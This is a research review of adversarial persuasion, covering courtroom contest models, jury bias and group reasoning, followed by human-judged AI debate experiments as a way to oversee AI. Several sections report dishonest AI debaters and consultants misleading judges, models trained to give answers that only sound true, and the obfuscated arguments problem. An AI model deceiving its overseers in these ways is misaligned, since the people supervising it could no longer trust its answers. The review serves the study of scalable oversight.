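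Both sides can hire a good speaker, rehearse their witnesses and repeat their main points. If they do so equally, neither has a presentational lead. Small leads also do little harm if they favor each side equally often. Suppose chance gives the rival a lead worth 0.7 in half the cases and gives the truthful side the same lead in the other half. The truthful side wins 50 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second, or 65 percent overall, compared with 67 percent if neither side ever had a lead. Larger leads reduce the average further, to 58 percent if each is worth 2.

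The two sides still pay for efforts that cancel out. With F at 0.7 and equal stakes, each side in the basic contest spends 21 percent of the amount in dispute. Together they spend 42 percent, and the verdict would have been the same if each had spent half as much.

More worryingly, some advantages go systematically to the side that is wrong. An honest expert who is 80 percent sure will say so, while a less scrupulous opponent will claim certainty. If that hedge shifts the judge by 0.35 toward the opponent, the truthful side loses 8 percentage points in the earlier example. Honest speakers also have some advantages. They don't have to keep an invented story consistent, and better-informed people are often more confident for good reason.

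Rebuttals also tend to take longer than the claims they answer. Suppose two debaters have six minutes each. One makes six false claims at a minute apiece, and the other needs two minutes to refute each one. Half the claims go unanswered, even if every refutation is perfect. Without a time limit, the truthful side can answer them all, but its case will be longer and probably harder to follow. A judge who takes length as a sign of strength may favor the longer case, while one who is swayed by how easy a case is to follow will not.

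The truthful side isn't necessarily the one that spends more, either. In *Expert Asymmetry*, Callister, Granato and Pang studied a decade of securities class actions, in which investors jointly sue a company. The investors' lawyers typically work for a share of the winnings and pay for experts in advance. Callister and colleagues argue that this makes defendants spend systematically more on experts. For example, a company gains by paying $100,000 for an expert who lowers its expected payment by $200,000. An investors' lawyer who receives 30 percent of the winnings would get only $60,000 from an equally useful expert, so wouldn't hire one at that price. The extra spending helps the truth when the company is in the right and hurts it otherwise.

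### Can competition correct a biased jury?

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, give the most hopeful account of how opposing advocates can help a poor judge. In their model of a civil trial, both parties pay to produce statistical evidence and then show the jury only part of it. The jury starts out biased and naively treats the evidence it sees as a random sample. It still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both parties choose to produce evidence.

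Suppose, for example, that 70 percent of the available evidence favours Thornton. Each search turns up one item at random and costs 0.21 percent of the amount in dispute. Each side shows the jury only the items that help its case, and the jury awards Thornton a share of the money equal to his share of the items shown. Thornton finds a helpful item in 7 searches out of 10 and the store in 3 out of 10, so a helpful item costs the store more than twice as much. Each side keeps searching until another helpful item would cost more than it gains.

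Thornton shows 70 items and the store shows 30. The jury arrives at 70 percent, which is right, even though it never noticed that both sides selected their evidence. The jury gets the right answer because evidence for a true claim is easier to find.

Now suppose the jurors favour the store from the start, as if they had already seen some items on its side:

| Jurors' initial bias, in items for the store | Items Thornton shows | Items the store shows | Jury's figure for Thornton |
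|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 20 | 70 | 10 | 70% |
| 40 | 75 | 0 | 65% |
| 100 | 83 | 0 | 45% |

A moderate bias doesn't change the result, because the store relies on the bias instead of searching for more evidence. The bias starts to distort the verdict when it is so strong that the store has no reason to produce any evidence. This is why Froeb and Kobayashi's result requires both parties to produce evidence.

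Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, tested the argument by letting parties decide whether to sue or defend. Strong jury bias then worsened the quality of the cases that plaintiffs filed and defendants fought. The table shows one possible reason. A bias of 20 items does not change the verdict, but it saves the store 20 expensive items, worth 14 percent of the amount in dispute, which makes weaker defences worth mounting. Farmer and Pecorino also found that making the loser pay the winner's costs, as English courts do, may worsen the effects of a strong bias.

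They also tried another form of jury bias and found that it generally did affect the outcome. In the example, if the jurors counted each of the store's items twice, perhaps because its witnesses had better credentials, the store's searches would also become more productive, and the jury would settle on 54 percent. Many presentational cues look more like this double counting than like a head start, which is a fixed amount that the opponent's evidence can outweigh. A confident or fluent witness gains something on every piece of testimony.

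The result also depends on equal stakes. If the store has three times as much to lose as Thornton has to gain, it searches longer and the jury arrives at 44 percent, the same figure as in the contest function. The jury must also be able to tell which side an item helps, which is easy for an email but hard for a disputed regression.

Froeb and Kobayashi later took a more guarded view of adversarial procedure. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000), they compare a court that works from the difference between the two parties' most favourable evidence with a neutral investigator who takes an average. The parties know more but the investigator is impartial, and neither system is better in every case.

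### How much merit counts in practice

Since these models can produce almost any win rate, the weight on merit has to be estimated from data. One source is judges' opinions of real jury verdicts. For *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided some 3,500 criminal trials that juries had heard. Judge and jury agreed in 78 percent of them. In another 19 percent the judge would have convicted where the jury acquitted, and in 3 percent the judge would have acquitted where the jury convicted.

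Judges and juries both convicted most defendants, so they would have agreed in about 61 percent of cases even if their verdicts had been unrelated. The actual figure is well above that, so something in the trials moved both in the same direction, perhaps most obviously the strength of the evidence. When Eisenberg and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2005, they found a similar rate of agreement, and convictions were more common in cases where people rated the evidence as stronger. But judge and jury had watched the same trial, so a persuasive lawyer or witness could have swayed both. People who rate the evidence after deciding may also adjust the rating to suit the verdict.

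Puzzles with a known answer avoid these problems. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test a rule. Suppose the cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a vowel always has an even number on the back. The right answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. *Due deference to denialism* reports that about 10 percent of people solve the standard version alone, and about 70 percent do after discussing it in a group.

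One explanation is Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory, which proposes that human reasoning evolved for producing and evaluating arguments with other people. People are lazy and biased when they defend their own views, but they examine other people's arguments more critically, so a group can do well even though each member reasons poorly alone. *Thinking together* lists studies in which discussion also improved lie detection, economic and political forecasts, medical diagnoses and judicial decisions.

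In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested another possible explanation for why groups improve, that everyone follows the most confident member. In two experiments they gave people written arguments against their answers to reasoning problems, with no sign of how confident the writer was. Many switched to the right answer, and hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. In two other experiments with real groups, the member who had the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident. Many participants then solved new problems of the same type alone, which they could not have done by deferring.

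So merit can outweigh confidence, at least on problems like these, where a listener can check the solution after hearing it. Once somebody points out that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, there is little left to dispute. This is the recognisable disclosure that Milgrom and Roberts's result requires. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* found that groups were modestly better than individuals at judging whether conclusions followed from their premises, a much smaller advantage than on the Wason task. A toxicologist's reasoning is harder to check than the answer to either task.

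Cues about whom to trust sometimes lead people to the truth when they hear no arguments. In *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, 78 percent of American and 87 percent of Japanese participants initially answered a question wrong. Most changed their minds after hearing an expert's correct opinion, whether they were given the expert's competence or agreement among experts as the reason to trust it. Confidence convinced most Americans but few Japanese participants, of whom 14 percent changed their minds for a confident expert and 11 percent for an unconfident one. Deferring helped because the expert was right, but a mistaken expert would have been just as persuasive with the same cues.

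### Prior beliefs

Judges' existing beliefs also affect how they respond to arguments. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, asked people how far they believed eight politically contentious claims and then had them rate arguments about such claims. One claim was that abortions should be legal in the United States (PsyPost, *people struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*). The arguments resembled those on social media, and some supported their conclusions much better than others. People's ratings depended more on whether they already agreed with the conclusion than on how good the argument was.

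People still noticed the quality of arguments. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, describes a related experiment in which participants again preferred arguments that matched their beliefs, but rated good arguments above both inconsistent ones and appeals to authority. Appeals to authority did worst. That is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about the influence of credentials, but an authority on social media is easier to dismiss than a toxicologist in the witness box.

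By the odds formula, a prior belief should affect what a judge concludes, but not how well a given set of premises supports a conclusion. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) found that prior beliefs did affect ratings of argument strength in two experiments with 840 British adults. People favourable to immigrants and people opposed to them each rated the arguments for their own side as stronger, although both groups read identical texts. A judge who does this counts the prior belief twice, once as a starting point and again in the weight of each argument.

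In the log-odds model, a juror's leaning of 1 against the truthful side outweighs an evidence lead of 0.7, leaving that side with a 43 percent chance of winning. With an equal leaning in its favor, the chance would be 85 percent. The difference comes from the jurors' leanings, not from the advocates' skill. An advocate may look persuasive because the audience already agreed, so experiments on persuasion should measure beliefs beforehand or assign advocates to sides at random.

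This bias is probably near its strongest in the political arguments. Jurors may have views about unions that affect how they judge Thornton's case, but few will already have an opinion about lethal doses. Replacing people with AI judges would not remove the problem. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested language models on 27,756 persuasive arguments and found that the models scored a bare assertion that agreed with their training higher than a well-made argument against it, even when told to judge only the rhetoric.

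### How much a truthful reply repairs

In *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, Schmid and Betsch (2019) tested what happens when a truthful advocate answers a persuasive falsehood in front of an ordinary audience. They ran six experiments, mostly on vaccination, with almost 1,200 participants. In the basic scenario, which later studies have reused, participants read that health authorities recommended a vaccine against dysomeria, a fictitious disease. They then followed a discussion in which a science denier argued against vaccination and an advocate for science either replied or did not.

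The reply used a topic rebuttal, a technique rebuttal, or both. A topic rebuttal gives the facts, such as evidence that the vaccine is safe. A technique rebuttal exposes the denier's method. For example, the British Psychological Society describes someone who objects that vaccines are not 100 percent safe. The advocate can point out that no medical procedure is, so the objection sets an impossible standard.

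When the advocate did not respond, people's attitudes to vaccination worsened and they became less willing to get vaccinated. Both kinds of reply reduced the damage, and combining them worked no better than using either alone. Schmid and Betsch found no sign that replying backfired, even among groups they considered vulnerable, such as American conservatives.

In the model, a topic rebuttal adds to the evidence lead, while a technique rebuttal lowers the weight on a misleading cue. The two worked about equally well, which suggests that an advocate short of time can choose whichever is easier to explain. Tone seems to matter less. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, a later study of social media, reports that a hostile tone changed the effect of a reply very little.

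The results were less consistent than the overall average suggests. Schmid and Betsch repeated the first experiment with students and a national sample, in Germany and the United States, and with spoken and written discussions. Pocket reports that neither kind of rebuttal differed significantly from silence in the climate change experiment. Participants may have already held firmer opinions about climate change than anyone could hold about dysomeria, or the experiment may have missed a moderate effect by chance.

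A good reply may reduce the damage from a falsehood without undoing it, so an audience that hears both may still end up further from the truth than one that heard neither. The experimenters had also established who was right and given that side's advocate a sound reply. In a real dispute, the truthful side has to find that reply in time, and the audience has to recognise that it is sound.

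## Whether human judges of AI debates find the truth

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers would train two equally capable systems to win debates against each other before a human judge. If false claims usually lose because the opponent refutes them in terms the judge can follow, this training should make the systems more truthful.

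The proposal therefore assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This is partly an assumption about people, so studying AI systems alone cannot test it. In 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that researchers should test debate with human judges, and that people could also play the debaters until AI systems were good enough to debate.

### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

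Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to read stories of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. For each multiple-choice question about a story, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

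The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. Depending on the round, they had the story alone, the story and the quotations, or the story, the quotations and the arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers considered the best alternative. On these, judges were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 percent with the quotations, and 71.7 percent with the arguments as well. The quotations seem to have helped, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

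Every ten extra words in an argument made the judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, although arguments for right and wrong answers were equally long on average. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding too many of them misleading.

The two writers in this experiment did not reply to each other, though replying may be the main point of a debate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a counter-argument to each argument and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. They used the better half of an initial 32 judges and let them decline to answer. Without any arguments, these 16 judges were right 74.8 percent of the time and wrong 17.5 percent. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2 percent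 of the time and wrong 20.7 percent. The difference was not significant, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers penalized wrong answers more heavily.

These are fair tests of whether arguments add anything to well-chosen evidence. They are less informative about judges who can get the evidence only through the arguments, because even the judges who saw no arguments had quotations from both sides and could search the story themselves.

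### Hiding the story from the judge

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used similar stories but did not let the judge read them. This created an information asymmetry, since the debaters could see evidence that the judge could not. Nineteen people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted exact quotations, so the judge knew that the debater had not invented them. The average debate revealed only 3.5 percent of the story.

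Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who defends one answer. The consultant defends the right answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when, so always believing the consultant makes the judge right 50 percent of the time. Consultancy imitates a risk in how developers train language models. People rate a model's answers, and if they can't distinguish true answers from ones that merely sound true, the model learns to give answers that sound true whether or not they are.

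The table shows how often judges chose the right answer. In a second pair of conditions, the language model GPT-4 replaced the human experts, but the judges were still people.

| Experts | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

The 10-point advantage of human debate is barely significant (p = 0.04), and the team began collecting consultancies months after the debates, so the two groups differ in other ways too. But the judges can't have known the answers beforehand, since in 91 percent of debates they started out between 45 and 55 percent sure of either answer.

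Judges who consulted GPT-4 did well largely because it argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. They were right 87 percent of the time when it defended a wrong answer and 74 percent of the time when it defended the right one. Dishonest human consultants, however, fooled judges 40 percent of the time.

Judges also had to say how likely each answer was, and Michael and colleagues scored them by the formula

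score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who stops immediately and says 50 percent scores −1. A judge who says 90 percent scores about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong, before the penalty for extra rounds. The average score was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, and the penalty accounts for at most 0.2 of the consultancy figure. The judges of consultancies were right about three times in four, but they were so overconfident when wrong that they would have scored better by stopping immediately and saying 50 percent.

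The researchers then read the roughly 24 human debates the judge got wrong. In 46 percent of them the honest debater had left out important evidence, in 38 percent the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25 percent the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either debater could reply. They blamed rhetoric and style in only 8 percent, though a judge swayed by style might not know it or say so. In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

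### When more persuasive debaters meant more accurate judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the hidden stories and verified quotations but used more effective AI debaters. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and the system kept the one a second copy of the model rated most persuasive. Twenty-one people judged questions from a set of 47. They were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after a consultancy, and 60 percent with no help. Letting them question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy.

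The result in the title comes mainly from judges that were themselves language models. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four language models with different methods of improving their arguments. They gave each debater an Elo rating, the system that chess players use, in which

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

Each debater had one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The gap between them measures its truth advantage, the extra chance of winning that comes from defending the right answer. If a debater rated 100 with the right answer and 0 with the wrong one debates a copy of itself, the right answer wins 64 percent of the time. If the debater becomes more persuasive and both ratings rise by 150, that percentage stays the same. Accuracy improves only if the rating for right answers rises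 more than the rating for wrong ones. If the ratings rise to 300 and 100, for example, the right answer wins 76 percent of the time.

In the tournament, the more persuasive a debater was overall, the greater its advantage from arguing the truthful side, and the more accurate the judge was when two copies of that debater debated each other.

There is only thin evidence that human judges are more accurate when the debaters are rated higher. People were less accurate when judging debates by two weaker models, with overall ratings of 79 and −60, than debates by GPT-4-Turbo, rated 141. But they were about equally accurate with both weaker models, even though the gap between those models' ratings was larger than the gap between GPT-4-Turbo and the better of the two. The weaker models also debated different questions, so some of the drop in accuracy may be due to harder questions.

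Persuasive skill doesn't favour the truth by itself. In the same study's consultancies, the model judge became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. The debates used the same stories and underlying models, so the difference presumably came from each debater having an opponent who had read the same text.

The text also mattered. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered the same way, so the story contained enough evidence to settle them. On such questions, a debater who gets better at finding quotations will usually find more for the right answer than for the wrong one. A dishonest debater could misinterpret a passage but couldn't make one up. Of the 16 judges who gave feedback, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations.

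Khan and colleagues also tested model judges on debates where the debaters could only argue or only quote. Accuracy fell when there were no quotations and was highest when there were only quotations, so the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could tell a different story and the judge would have no way to tell.

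This set-up nearly meets the conditions under which Milgrom and Roberts expect competition to protect a naive judge, because both sides have the evidence, neither can forge it, and an ordinary reader can usually understand it. But when two toxicologists disagree about a lethal dose, no single text contains the answer, and the jury may not understand the passages they quote.

The finding about accuracy also concerns debaters of equal skill. A truth advantage makes lying harder, but a sufficiently better persuader can still overcome it. If the debater from the earlier example, rated 100 with the right answer and 0 with the wrong one, defends the truth against an opponent who is 200 points stronger, the opponent's rating with the wrong answer is 200, and the truth wins only 36 percent of the time.

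### Judges who already have an opinion

Hardly anyone has an opinion about an obscure science-fiction story before the debate starts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people do. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One such question was whether homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking aerosols. In debates, two copies of the model GPT-4o argued from sources that the researchers supplied, and in consultancies there was only one. Judges answered before and after each of the 896 sessions:

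| Judges' prior views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. Both groups gained about 7 points from debate, and the difference arises because consultancy made the mainstream judges worse. The 4.7-point advantage was not significant, and neither was the difference in how the two groups responded.

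Judges who held the mainstream view in general and those who didn't started with nearly the same accuracy, so holding it helped little with particular claims. For example, someone who believes that masks work may reject a true claim about the limits of cloth masks.

Consultancy did so poorly because judges tended to follow the consultant. The published breakdown implies that judges ended up right in 84 percent of sessions when the consultant was right, but in only 37 percent when the consultant was wrong. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of consultancies, compared with 8.6 percent of debates.

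The judges' confidence was also more informative after a debate than after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The average was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, so judges who heard a single advocate did worse on average than if they had always said 50 percent, as in the study with human consultants.

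Rahman and colleagues tested claims about climate change too, but only with language models as judges. Those results don't show whether people with strong views on climate change would also benefit.

### A gain from a low start

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed the hidden text. Their five experiments with people had 507 participants in all. The questions came from ten areas of science and technology that most people know little about. For one question, participants had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and gave up. Each participant answered a question, then either read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and then answered the same question again.

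Two groups besides the main debate group also read debates and later discussed them. The table gives their answers from before the discussion. The numbers of people who switched are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to right | Switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
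| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, then discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The main debate group gained 16 points, which is statistically significant (p = 0.028). But it started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. If that low score was partly bad luck, the group would probably have improved when it answered again, even without reading anything. No group simply answered twice, so it is uncertain how much of the gain came from this effect.

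If everyone had guessed afresh, accuracy would be expected to return to 50 percent, which would explain 8.7 of the 16.3 points gained, or about half. But about 46 people would then have changed their answers, and only 23 did. If those 23 had changed their minds regardless of whether they were right, about 13 or 14 would have corrected a mistake and 9 or 10 would have made a new one, since 54 of the 92 started out wrong. The gain would then have been about 4 points. A return towards 50 percent therefore plausibly accounts for between a quarter and a half of the improvement.

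The other two debate groups are useful here because they started near 50 percent. They gained 11 and 4 points, neither of which was significant by itself. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent among 324 people. Debate corrected 58 people and misled 25, an imbalance that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Combining groups after seeing the results is less convincing than a planned test, but it suggests that the benefit is real and closer to 10 points than to 16.

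The final accuracy is less impressive than the gain. In the main debate group, 53 of 92 people ended up right, and random guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The group's 9-point lead over consultancy at the end could also easily be chance (p ≈ 0.25).

Carro and colleagues also asked participants a general question about the topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft have ever existed. In the main debate group, accuracy on the specific question rose from 61.7 to 70.2 percent among people with the right general belief, and from 20.0 to 44.4 percent among those with the wrong one. The second group improved much more, though it had more room to improve, and most of its members still chose the wrong answer after reading a good case for the right one. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale but did not improve average accuracy.

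If people learn about a subject from a debate, they should also do better on related questions. Another 89 participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They were right 50.6 percent of the time on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4 percent on the second, after it, which was not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because 58.4 percent is close to the 57.6 percent in the main debate group. But the true difference between those groups could be anything from about 15 points one way to 13 the other, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the benefit transfers.

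### What seems to decide whether debate works

People were right 88 percent of the time after debates in Khan and colleagues' study and about 59 percent of the time in Carro and colleagues'. The evidence available to the judge is an obvious possible cause, though the studies differ in too many ways to isolate one. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers. The other insisted that no reliable supersonic airliner had existed, so there had been nothing to ban. A quotation that both sides had to accept would have settled the matter, but participants had none and had to decide which confident assertion to believe.

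A debate can also help judges more when they cannot see the evidence themselves. A judge who has never seen the story can learn from every genuine quotation, while one who has already skimmed it, as in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, has less to learn. But hiding the evidence helps the judge only if the advocates reveal it honestly or someone checks what they reveal. Otherwise, it makes lying easier.

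Part of the benefit may come simply from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates this from the effect of the exchange, using a language model as the judge. In one condition, the judge heard two consultants who defended opposite answers without debating each other:

| What the model judge heard | Easy questions | Hard questions |
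|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two separate consultants | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The second advocate accounted for nearly the whole improvement on easy questions and for 5.3 of the 9 points on hard ones. The judge was also as accurate after debates with one turn, in which nobody can reply, as after debates with two. These debaters may have been bad at rebuttal, or the judge may have been bad at following it. If human judges behave similarly, much of debate's advantage over consultancy is weak evidence about whether lies are hard to defend under attack.

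The gap in ability between judge and debaters probably matters too, but most of the evidence again comes from model judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found, according to Carro and colleagues, that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It made no difference on code and logic tasks where the debaters had no such advantage and no extra information. This makes sense, because an opponent who is no better than the judge at spotting errors has little to point out.

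A very large gap between judge and debaters may also be harmful. When language models judged the debates of Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Kenton and colleagues had found in 2024 that debates without hidden information could make a model judge less accurate if it was much weaker than the debaters, or if it was the same model. Debate may therefore work best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters but can still follow them. But human judges improved even though they presumably know much less about these subjects than Claude Opus 4.5. Carro and colleagues did not vary the gap for human judges, so their results don't show when it becomes too large.

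The honest debater must also be able to find the flaw in the opponent's case. In 2020 the AI researcher Beth Barnes described how this can fail, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. Challenging a step at random has a 1 percent chance of finding the flawed one. The dishonest debater may not know where the mistake is either, so questioning them won't necessarily reveal it.

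A simple model shows how finding a flaw and recognising it combine. If the judge is right whenever the honest debater finds the flaw and the judge recognises it, and otherwise guesses, then

accuracy = 50% + 50% × (chance of finding the flaw × chance of recognising it)

If both chances are 90 percent, accuracy is about 90 percent. If either drops to 20 percent, accuracy falls to 59 percent, close to what people achieved in the debates without verified evidence. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether the debater or the judge was at fault, and the two problems have different remedies.

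When people misjudged debates about hidden stories, the debaters were mostly at fault. Khan and colleagues read all of these misjudged debates and found that the correct debater had chosen poor quotations in 67 percent of them, while the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25 percent. Better debaters should therefore raise accuracy on questions of that kind, and today's models are much stronger than GPT-4-Turbo. Better debaters would help less where the judge can't recognise a sound objection, which seems to have happened with the hard maths problems in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment.

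## How style and speaking order sway verdicts in AI debates

A judge of an AI debate may pick the wrong answer because the evidence is thin, a debater is unskilled, or a debater's style is misleading. To isolate the effect of style, Liu and colleagues changed one debater's style, kept the opponent's words the same, and asked 369 people for a verdict.

In one of their four detective stories, a diamond necklace vanishes from a bedroom during a cocktail party. The culprit, Fiona Duncan, wears pointed heels that leave marks in thick carpet. Colonel Barrow is innocent, but his baggy suit has large pockets. For each story, one debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had found most suspicious.

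Each debater set out the facts, made an argument and gave a rebuttal. They could interpret the facts but not invent any. Each judge read one debate, without seeing the story, and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

Liu and colleagues tested four styles:

- Anchoring: the debater keeps returning to one early fact and treats it as the point that everything else must outweigh.
- Fallacies: the debater relies on faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
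- Jargon: the debater describes ordinary evidence in legal or forensic terms.
- Verbosity: the debater uses more words and adds a supporting reason.

There were 64 styled debates and four plain ones. The same side spoke first in every version of a story.

| Debate | People | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72 | 71% |
| First speaker has the style | 148 | 67% |
| Second speaker has the style | 149 | 50% |

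Moving the style from the second speaker to the first raised the first speaker's share by 17 percentage points. The average shift towards the styled side was half of that, 8.6 points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002).

The plain debates don't fit this summary well, because their figure is the highest of the three. It should lie between the other two if a style helped both speakers equally. Taken at face value, the styles helped the second speaker a lot and the first speaker not at all. The plain group had only 72 people, so this could be chance (p ≈ 0.06 on the published counts), and the comparison between the two styled groups doesn't depend on the plain group.

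Average accuracy was just over 51 percent with or without the styles, which the true and false sides used equally often. But the published totals imply that judges named the culprit about 60 percent of the time when the true side had the style and about 43 percent when the false side had it. In the styled debates, the styled side won 59 percent of the verdicts and the true side won 52 percent, so having the style helped a debater win more than being on the true side did.

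### A pooled effect without significant parts

The separate estimates for the four styles are much less certain:

| Style | People | Shift towards the styled side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Every interval includes zero, so none of the styles has a significant effect by itself. This is only weak evidence that the styles have no effect. If each style shifted verdicts by 8.6 points, the standard error with about 75 people per style would be nearly 6 points, and a test would detect the shift only about one time in three. All four tests would miss it about one time in five. Pooling the groups halves the standard error, which is why the combined effect is significant.

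The pooled result shows that the four styles moved verdicts on average, but not that each one did. Two styles with effects of 17 points and two with no effect would also average about 8.6. The four estimates are too close together for such an extreme split to be likely, but one of the styles could easily have very little effect. The experiment also gives no reason to rank the styles, since differences as large as those in the table would be common if all four were equally effective (p = 0.96).

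The pooled effect isn't due only to verbosity and the extra reason that came with it, since the other three styles average 7.8 points. Fallacies make an argument worse, so judges who followed merit should have moved away from it. The estimate instead suggests that judges moved toward fallacious arguments, but it is too uncertain to be conclusive.

### Noticing the style

After giving their verdicts, people said whether they had noticed biased debating, which the questionnaire defined as features of style, presentation or reasoning that might influence a judge. Fifty-five percent said they had in the styled debates, compared with 49 percent in the plain ones. Only 30 percent correctly identified the styled side, and 11 percent identified the style.

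The people who named the right side had chosen it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others (p = 0.014). Perhaps noticing the style helped them resist it. But they answered this question after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a debater's case may be more willing to call that debater biased. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Spotting the styled side did not make people more accurate either. Those who spotted it were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for everyone else. This is expected because the true side had the style in half of the debates, so a judge who marks down the style will mark down true claims along with false ones. Noticing the style would help more if dishonest debaters used it more often than honest ones.

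Experience did not clearly help judges resist the influence of style. Those familiar with the style in their debate followed it just as often as those who weren't. Judges who said they knew detective stories well were right 42 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for those who didn't, but the difference was barely significant and was one of several that Liu and colleagues checked. The most confident judges were right less than half the time.

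Of the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, and the rest 46 percent. But nearly all of the benefit came from the necklace story, where the heel marks pointed to the culprit and the figures were 85 and 25 percent. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. The overall benefit may therefore be due more to one good clue than to a generally useful habit of relying on physical evidence. Judges who relied mainly on such evidence still sided with the styled debater 69 percent of the time.

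### How far the result carries

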